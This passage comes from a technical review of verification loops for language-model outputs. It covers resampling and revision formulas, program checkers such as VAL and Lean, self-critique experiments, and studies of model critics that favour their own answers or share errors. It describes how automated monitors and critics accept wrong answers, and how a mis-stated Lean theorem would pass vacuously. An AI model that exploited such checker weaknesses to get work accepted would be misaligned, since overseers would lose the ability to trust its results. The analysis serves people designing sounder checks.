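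Precision is 96% for easy tasks and 37% for hard ones, which averages to 72% across all tasks. Putting the average accuracy of 56% into the formula instead gives 84%, which is too high because easy tasks finish early. After one rejection, 83% of the remaining tasks are hard. Among programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are right, but this falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. The odds for each task stay the same, but later attempts go mostly to tasks the generator usually gets wrong.

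This matters when accepting a wrong answer does harm. Suppose accepting a right answer is worth 1, accepting a wrong one is worth $-c$, and giving up is worth 0. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if more than $c/(1+c)$ of the answers accepted at that attempt are right. In this example, the loop should stop after two attempts if $c = 1$ (a threshold of 50%) and after one if $c = 4$ (80%). If $c = 10$ (91%), the harness shouldn't use this generator at all.

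The critic's error rates also vary between tasks. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most tasks but many for a few. On GPQA, the model critics' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. When average error rates were used, the forecast gain from making nine critic calls instead of one was 10.0 points at 64 samples, but the real gain was 4.8. Using each calibration task's own rates gave a forecast of 4.6.

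### Can a weaker model resample its way to a stronger one?

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a cheap model with many attempts could match an expensive model with one. They used the small set of unit tests that comes with each HumanEval and MBPP task as the critic, and the larger hidden test suites in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which programs were actually correct. The generators ranged from Vicuna 7B and Code Llama to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Each wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ (1,000 for one of the weakest) and 50 on MBPP+.

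Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

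The team then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong program accepted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, with no penalty for computation, and calculated the average reward for limits of up to 200 attempts. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and across the study it was often below ten. But for the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain why these models differed.

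These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from the numbers. But if a check has fixed error rates and accepts some wrong answers, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) depends on the generator's accuracy. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also derives this relation for checks that accept every right answer.

A stronger generator's mistakes are also harder to catch, which has the opposite effect. With HumanEval's original tests as the critic, Iyengar measured false acceptance rates, the share of wrong programs that pass, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their "false positive rate", like the one Shinn and colleagues report, is the share of passing programs that are wrong, or one minus precision. Both findings can be true, because precision also depends on how often the generator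 is right. Precision is 88% for a weak generator that is right 10% of the time if the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, and 96% for a strong one that is right 88% of the time if they accept 31%.

Sometimes the opposing effect is large enough to close the gap. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that with a fixed model as critic, weak generators could nearly match stronger ones after filtering. The gains were greatest for weak to medium generators. The critic detected their errors often and still recognised most of their right answers. For example, suppose the critic accepts 90% of right answers. A generator that is right 30% of the time and has 5% of its wrong answers accepted reaches 89% accuracy after filtering, while one that is right 60% of the time and has 20% of its wrong answers accepted reaches 87%. Whether a weaker model can catch up therefore depends on how well the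 critic detects that model's mistakes, so a developer who changes the generator has to measure the false acceptance rate $f$ again.

### Revision loops

A revision loop starts from the last answer, so the resampling formula doesn't apply. Suppose that in each round the generator fixes a wrong answer with probability $a$ and breaks a right one with probability $b$, and no check stops the loop. If $x_k$ is the accuracy after $k$ rounds, then

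$$x_{k+1} = (1-b)\,x_k + a\,(1-x_k)$$

Accuracy stops changing when the gains equal the losses, $a(1-x) = bx$, which gives $x = a/(a+b)$. Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by $1-a-b$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the limit is 67%. A generator that starts at 80% falls to 76%, 73% and 71% in the first three rounds, while one that starts at 40% rises towards 67%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They asked each model the same question again for five rounds, without outside feedback. Rates from a single round closely predicted later accuracy, and changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

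One round of revision improves accuracy only if $a/b$ is greater than the current odds of a right answer. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose this rule for deciding whether to continue. The required ratio rises steeply as the generator gets better. At 75% accuracy, the generator must fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it breaks right ones, and at 95%, more than 19 times, as Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*. At 95%, a generator that breaks more than one right answer in 19 will lose accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

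Two results from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly. Revision fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones, yet its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The initial score is unusually low for this model, so some of the gain may come from how the study extracted answers. Across all 29 models, revision reduced accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the yes-or-no questions and in 10 of 28 on the mathematics problems.

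The two rates depend on what the model is given as well as on the model itself. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When it also received material written by another model, it broke 100. The rates can also change from round to round. For open-ended answers, *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that right answers turned wrong at an increasing rate with more revisions, and accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. The formula's limit may therefore be too high for long loops.

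### Stopping at the first accepted answer

A sound check that stops the loop at the first accepted answer removes the loss. If the check is also complete, the generator never revises a right answer, so $b$ is effectively zero and revision can only raise accuracy. The generator whose accuracy would have fallen from 80% towards 67% instead reaches 93% after five revisions and 98% after ten. If the check is sound but not complete, it may reject a right answer and the generator may then break it, but the loop can't accept the broken version.

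Reitich reanalyses an older experiment with GPT-4 that shows the difference on 200 mathematics problems. Unaided revision reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183. Since nine answers were wrong at the start, the model must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers used the known solutions to exclude right answers from revision, the number rose from 191 to 195. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in five newer tests on multiple-choice questions. Telling a model only whether its answer was right gave higher accuracy than asking it to reflect, by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and up to 7.4 for GPT-4o. The gain comes partly from the format, because ruling out one of four options makes guessing easier.

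An imperfect check leaves the loop somewhere between these cases. Let $R$ and $W$ be the probabilities that the loop ends with a right answer when the current answer is right or wrong. Then

$$R = t + (1-t)\,[(1-b)R + bW], \qquad W = (1-f)\,[aR + (1-a)W]$$

With $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, these give $R = 99.6\%$ and $W = 64.0\%$. A generator that starts at 80% accuracy ends at 92%, compared with 67% without a check. Resampling with the same critic would reach 97%, because a fresh answer is right 80% of the time while a revision fixes a wrong one only 20% of the time. Revision does better than resampling when feedback raises the fix rate above the accuracy of a fresh attempt. For a generator with 30% accuracy and a fix rate of 50%, the revision loop reaches 87%, compared with 79% for resampling.

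## How much does a sound checker add over a model's own judgement?

Researchers measure the value of a sound and complete checker by running the same loop twice, once with the model checking its own answers and once with a program checking them. In the best-known comparison, which used GPT-4, the loop with the program was far more accurate. Newer models solve many of the same puzzles unaided, so a checker improves their accuracy less.

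### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four sets: Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and the team used puzzles 901 to 1,000 from a list ordered by how long people need to solve them. In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with disguised names for the actions and objects.

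Programs can check all four. For Game of 24, a mathematics library evaluates the expression. For the block puzzles, a validator called VAL goes through the plan one move at a time, checking that each move's preconditions hold at that point (for example, the hand can't lift a block that has another on top) and that the last move reaches the goal.

Each loop ran for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 to judge it. After a rejection, the next prompt contained all the earlier answers and criticisms. In the comparison loop the program did the judging, and GPT-4 learned either only that its answer was wrong or also what the first error was. The team also tried resampling, with the program checking each fresh answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

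| Problem set | Single answer | Self-critique | Program: "wrong" only | Program: first error named | Program: 15 fresh draws | Program: 25 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique did worse than a single answer on every set except Blocksworld. GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings (4.2%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (6.5%), so its approval was almost no evidence that a colouring was correct. On Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. When the critic rejects so many correct answers, the loop nearly always runs to the last round and submits the latest answer, even if an earlier one was correct.

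The Game of 24 result is harder to explain because GPT-4's error rates as a critic were moderate. It accepted 10.4% of wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of correct ones. The resampling formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts about 26% accuracy after 15 rounds, but the loop reached 3%. The error rates came from puzzles 1 to 1,000 and the loop ran only on the last 100, so the critic may have been worse on those. The prompts also filled up with GPT-4's own mistaken criticism. Some of its verdicts contradicted its arithmetic. Of the correct expressions, it calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% but marked only 79.1% as correct.

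### What the feedback adds

Resampling answers and checking them with the program kept most of the gain. With 25 draws, this beat the loop that gave only "wrong" as feedback on every set, and its prompts stay short because they don't carry the history. The program mattered more than the extra attempts. When the team took the most common of 15 answers without any checker, accuracy was about the same as for a single answer.

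Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made very little difference. That fits three of the four sets but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87% and listing every error gave 83%, both well above the 72% from 25 fresh draws. On 100 problems, chance could easily explain a difference of two or three points, but not the 27-point gain from naming the first error.

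The kind of error reported probably explains some of this. If VAL reports that the fourth move is impossible, the first three moves are still usable, whereas a report that an expression equals 12 instead of 24 gives little idea of which expression would work. But VAL gave the same kind of report on Mystery Blocksworld, where accuracy stayed at or below 10%, so the benefit also depends on whether GPT-4 can use the report.

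### Several critics at once

Stechly and colleagues recommend LLM-Modulo, a design for planning that Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) set out in *Position*. A model proposes a plan, and several critics each check one aspect of it, such as timing or cost. The harness accepts the plan only if every critic does. Otherwise it adds the objections to the next prompt. The combined check is sound if each critic is sound for its own part and the parts together cover the specification. Models can also help convert plans into a format the critics can read, and help write the critics.

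Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, applied the design to 180 requests from a travel-planning benchmark. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400 to spend. The critics checked the plan's format, explicit requirements such as the budget, and "commonsense" ones such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With up to ten rounds, the share of plans that met every requirement rose from 4.4% to 20.6% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0% to 5.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With only one group of critics, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached between 1.1% and 2.8%.

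The starting scores were low because a plan passes only if it meets every requirement. GPT-4-Turbo's first plans met 85% of the individual commonsense requirements, but only 26% of the plans met all of them.

The team built the critics from the benchmark's own grading rules, so a plan that passes all the critics also passes the grader. Nearly four in five requests failed because the model did not produce an acceptable plan within ten rounds. The experiment is a fair estimate of what a perfect check could add for these models, but a real traveller doesn't supply the grading rules in code. GPT-4-Turbo could write most of the critics with only small corrections, but the researchers knew what to correct because they had working versions for comparison.

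### Self-correction without the answer key

Some early reports of models correcting themselves came from experiments that included a sound checker that was easy to miss. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated several of these experiments with and without the known answers. In the older GPT-4 experiment that Reitich reanalysed, revision helped on school mathematics only when the answer key decided which answers to revise. Without the key, a second round of revision lowered GPT-4's accuracy further, from 91.5% to 89.0%.

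One round of self-correction halved GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1%. With the answer key, its accuracy rose to 89.7%, partly because it had fewer options left to guess from. Huang and colleagues also tried three self-correction prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none improved on the first answers.

Someone who knows the solution can act as the checker without meaning to. If they keep asking the model to try again until its answer is correct, the result is weak evidence of how the model would do without them. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner.

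A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. In one task from *Self-Refine*, the model writes text that includes a given set of words. When Huang and colleagues reran it, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. They then stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, and the first drafts scored 81.8. Revising those drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, used such objections to set a standard for judging the whole literature. A fair test gives the generator the best available prompt and any tool that could help it directly. Otherwise, the second attempt may be better only because the model had more information. In work published up to May 2024, they found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks when prompted to give itself feedback, without outside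 help. The exceptions were tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, or after training on large sets of feedback.

Kamoi and colleagues see producing the feedback as the bottleneck, because the studies they reviewed widely agreed that models can improve an answer when the feedback is reliable. A later experiment shows that this isn't true of every model. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that followed countable rules, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

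Model size explains only some of that range. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first draft doesn't explain it. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B both revised drafts that GLM had written, Llama reached the required length in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. Runs that failed often returned to an earlier draft word for word, and in such runs even a perfect checker can only stop the model from submitting a bad text.

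### The same critic with and without tools

Most of these comparisons replace the model's judgement completely. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, kept the model as critic and varied only whether it had a tool. For factual questions, the model searched the web for evidence about its answer, wrote a critique and revised the answer, up to three times. For mathematics problems it wrote a program and saw the output of running it. For toxic language, it received scores from Perspective API, an online service that rates how offensive a text is. In the version without tools, the model had to supply the evidence or the scores itself. These are the results for ChatGPT, averaged over three datasets in each of the first two rows:

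| Task and measure | Before critique | Critique without tools | Critique with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, F1 (word overlap with the right answer) | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics programs, % correct | 76.5 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Toxic output, % of prompts (lower is better) | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

In mathematics, 5.5 points of ChatGPT's 7-point gain came without a tool, although Gou and colleagues stress how much the tools matter. Running a program shows whether it crashes and what number it returns, but not whether that number answers the question. A web search brings in facts the model may not have, and most of the gain on factual questions depended on it. The large drop in toxicity calls for some caution because Perspective API both guided the model's revisions and scored the final texts.

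By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, a critic with web access has an unfair advantage over a generator without it. Gou and colleagues also tested a generator that searched while answering, and critiquing its answers afterwards with search still raised average F1 from 61.6 to 68.0.

### What newer models have changed

The claim that models cannot check their own plans weakened before reasoning models (which write out a long chain of thought before they answer) were common. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model. Self-critique alone raised its accuracy on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. When Gemini judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict, self-critique did almost as well as a loop that used VAL, an external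 plan checker.

The main difference from earlier attempts was the prompt, which defined each action and instructed the model to go through the plan, check each precondition and write out the resulting state, as VAL does. This fits the earlier suggestion that the argument from complexity applies to a model when it follows an efficient checking procedure. But Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld, and Gemini's score on a hard set of delivery problems rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. In some experiments the critic also saw worked examples whose verdicts agreed with a validator's, so it had a little outside help.

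Reasoning models have changed the generator even more. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks, far harder than those given to GPT-4. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan:

| Solver | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, names replaced by random strings |
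|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Kambhampati had taken GPT-4's failure on disguised problems as a sign that it was retrieving plans from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the original names were removed. It recognised some of the disguised puzzles from their structure, but it also solved nearly as many tasks as before in the four domains it did not recognise. The conventional planner still uses far less computation, often a few seconds on one processor core.

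*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models working alone with a system in which the model translates the problem into a formal language, a validator checks the translation and a conventional planner finds the plan. On four sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini-3-flash averaged about 98% both alone and with the system, while GPT-5.4 rose from 28% alone to 98% with the system.

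GPT-5.4's low score is odd because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% alone. GPT-5.4's settings may explain part of it. The gain also reflects more than checking, because the planner takes over the search for a plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 harder tasks unsolved. A user can't tell from its average score whether a particular plan is valid, but can find out by running VAL. For a strong generator, this ability to check individual plans may be more useful than the few points a checker adds to the average.

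Reasoning models also check their own work, but they make different mistakes from GPT-4. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks errors in long chains of thought. When a model went back to verify an impossible step, it passed the step 57% of the time on Game of 24 and 49% on planning problems. But it rejected a correct solution it already had in under 1% of cases, whereas GPT-4 often failed by discarding right answers. This suggests that revision now rarely breaks right answers on such puzzles, which matters because the rate at which it does so limits accuracy in the revision formula. The figures for impossible steps concern parts of a solution, so they can't be compared directly with the false acceptance rates above.

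A sound checker can also save computation on problems that the model would have solved anyway. In the same traces, even successful runs on Game of 24 produced 57% of their text after they had already found the right expression. *interwhen* (2026) describes a harness that extracts expressions from the model's reasoning as the model produces it and evaluates them with a program. If an expression uses all four numbers and equals 24, the harness inserts a message to that effect and the model stops.

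### Deterministic checks in an agent's controller

Few agent tasks have a complete checker like VAL. Afoud and Wu's pilot study of VReAct used much weaker checks. A small model in that study never finished its linked look-ups without the checks, but got eight of ten right with them. The controller tested whether there was an answer, whether it had the right type (a person or organisation, if the question began with "who"), and whether it was only an error message from a tool. An optional check looked for the answer in the retrieved text. Each check can be sound for its own condition, but passing all of them doesn't establish that the answer is right.

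These checks were still useful. Across the whole study, nine rejections led the model to a different answer that the controller then accepted. Eight came from these checks, which required no model calls, and one came from a model critic. The critic had noticed that the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, and three lines of code were enough to catch that error from then on. Afoud and Wu suggest running a model critic during development and writing code checks for the errors it catches repeatedly.

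Their failures show the limits of such checks. When the harness first split each question into smaller ones, the number of right answers fell from eight in ten to one in ten. In one question, the agent had to identify the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the coast of North America for England. It picked the wrong man at the second step and then searched for facts about him. Each intermediate answer passed every check because it was a name of the right type that appeared in a retrieved paragraph. A model critic that reviewed the plans in advance did not help. It rejected all five it reviewed on the grounds that they did not guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan can do.

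In informal runs with larger models, the agents finished without checks but sometimes gave fluent answers that the evidence didn't support. The model critic rejected some of these answers, but the deterministic checks did not. These were only a few runs, but the result fits what the checks were written to test.

### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics comes closest to a complete specification with a sound checker. In Lean, the language of the Riemann hypothesis proof mentioned earlier, every statement is a type, in roughly the sense in which "whole number" is a type in a programming language. A proof is an expression that has that type. This is a complete example:

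```
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

Modus ponens is the rule that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true. In Lean, a proof `h` that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The expression `h p` applies that function to `p`, a proof of P. Lean checks the step by confirming that `h` takes a proof of P and that `p` is one. If `p` proved something else, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

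A long proof combines many such steps, each relying on definitions, axioms or results that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks every step. It examines only the finished expression, so a generator can freely guess, search or borrow ideas.

A sound checker makes it possible to trust proofs that nobody has read in full. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The Riemann hypothesis proof ran to 17 million lines. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

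What people still have to read is the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in Lean like this:

```
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, if n is greater than 2 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. If the author had typed `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`, no value of a would satisfy the condition, because ℕ contains only the whole numbers from zero upwards. The theorem would then be true because it applied to nothing, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A test run that reports success because there were no tests has the same defect.

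A reader must also check that the proof adds no axioms and leaves no gaps. Lean's `sorry` command lets an author skip a step and return to it later. Both checks are easy to automate, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a skipped step shows up in that list.

Definitions take more care. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which many textbooks introduce as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. That sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the hypothesis is about values outside that region. Lean's mathematical library assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge. If someone defined the zeta function by the sum alone, it would be zero at nearly every point where the hypothesis says it isn't, and Lean would correctly accept a short disproof of a statement labelled "Riemann hypothesis". Only someone who knew the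 intended definition of the zeta function would notice the mistake.

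## What is gained by giving the critic a fresh context or a different model?

Most agent tasks have no checker as reliable as VAL or Lean, so developers often rely on a model to judge the answer by reading it, without running anything. If that model is also the generator, it may miss its own mistakes. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the prompt, starting a fresh context (everything the model receives as input, including the conversation so far), or using a different model. Using a separate reviewer agent often changes all three at once, so finding out which change helps requires controlled experiments.

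### The same error in a different place

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model corrects an error more often when the error seems to come from someone else. Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In the first condition, for example, the user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3. In the second, the wrong answer appeared as though the model had produced it, and the model continued from there. Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with a planted reasoning error, and 448 solutions in which language models had made real errors.

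The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when an error is in the model's own turn instead of the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message, and 28% when it is in its own turn, has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, which does not mean that they missed 64.5% of all errors.

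Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost matching the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models could therefore already correct these errors without a new context or a second model. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary instruction datasets, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however", while in two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 or more. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so this argument for a separate critic is weaker for current models.

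Moving an error out of the model's turn also helps less with real mistakes. Many of the planted errors are ones the model would never have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The move helps a lot if the model can easily see that the error is wrong, and much less if the model would make the same mistake again.

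Telling a critic who wrote an answer can also change its verdict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored selections that models had made on a task with no right answer. They gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. Without labels, the preference for their own work disappeared. A harness can avoid this bias by not telling the critic who wrote the answer. Labelling everything as someone else's work would make the critic stricter, but it may then also reject more correct answers.

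### A fresh session

In a long session, the critic also sees the instructions, drafts and reasoning that led to the answer. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether removing them helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as one that made a business-day function count Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

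Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, rather than the share of accepted answers that are right. Recall is the share of planted errors that the review finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. If a piece has five planted errors and a review reports four problems, two of which match, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. These are the averages:

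| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session: only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session: the full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session: the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session: the full history and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same session was not significant (p = 0.26), so the experiment doesn't show that a fresh session is better than asking the model to check its work once.

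The first version of the paper made a stronger claim. While revising it, Song found that 92% of the findings from one of the three runs of single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the findings were the model's real output and excluded the run. It had the lowest score of the three, and including it would have made the fresh session's lead over every other condition significant. The fresh session also came first in only one of its three runs.

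Even the comparison that held up is flawed because the model wrote its reviews in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the others. The experiment used only one model, which did not find much more than a quarter of the planted errors in any condition. Some of the findings that matched no planted error may have been real faults.

Surprisingly, the reviewer did worse when it also saw the original request, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). This doesn't show that critics are generally better off without the request, because a reviewer could notice many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, from the work alone. A critic needs the request to tell when a well-written program solves the wrong problem.

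A fresh context also leaves the model unchanged. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Every model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After the researchers adjusted for lenient critics and for generators whose errors are easy to accept, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the critic had made the error itself. At those odds, a critic that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 70 to 90% of its own.

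Jin and colleagues also asked each model to answer the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. Anchoring on the earlier answer can't explain these repeated errors.

### Favouritism or a shared mistake

Self-preference is a judge's undeserved preference for its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for it on verdicts that are factually right or wrong. Their judges read programs and predicted, without running them, whether each would pass particular hidden tests. The team divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own programs by its average rate on programs from unrelated model families. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several others.

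GPT-5's ratio is probably less serious than it sounds. Its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so the ratio most likely compares a low error rate with a very low one. The faults in GPT-5's programs are also probably harder to find than those in a weaker model's, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty and judge quality. On a set of simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, nearly all ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were significantly above 1.

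The size of the bias also depends on how researchers measure it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found some self-preference in every model that judged medical answers. One GPT judge gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the reported self-preference has another cause. When a judge wrongly prefers its own answer, it is judging a question it got wrong, so it may be choosing more or less at random. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge preferred that one. When they repeated four earlier studies, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results were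 no longer statistically significant. Most of the models were older, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

The same explanation may cover part of the medical result, since a model's own wrong answers come from questions it can't answer, while other models' wrong answers include some it could have answered correctly. Either cause leads the loop to accept wrong answers. Hiding the author may stop a critic from favouring its own work, but it doesn't help with questions the critic would also get wrong. For those, the harness needs a critic that makes different mistakes.

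### A critic from another model family

Lu and colleagues' study of verifier gain, the accuracy that filtering adds in the long run, is the broadest test of this idea. It covered 37 models from seven families and nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku and mathematics to general knowledge. Every critic received the same prompt, which asked it to grade the answer as a teacher would grade a student's, even when the answer was its own. The comparison therefore changes the model but not the prompt.

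Among the 21 models in the main comparison, Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when the critic came from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own family more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

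The team also measured how similar the models' solutions were, using numerical representations of the text. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the critic accepted, and for pairs from different families, the gain fell as similarity rose. This is a correlation across pairs of models, but similarity is more useful for developers to check than the company's name. Family is a loose category even in this study, because its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained. Three of the four families in the main comparison therefore share a Qwen origin.

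A developer can't use these averages to decide which critic to choose for a particular generator. The gain depends on how often the generator is right, and a strong model that checks other families' answers will often be checking weaker generators, whose accuracy has more room to rise. If the generator is the best model available, any critic from another family will be weaker at the task, and its lower similarity to the generator has to make up for that.

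### Errors that different models share

A second model helps only if it rejects wrong answers that the first would accept. Suppose two critics accept a false claim with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The probability that both accept it is

$$f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

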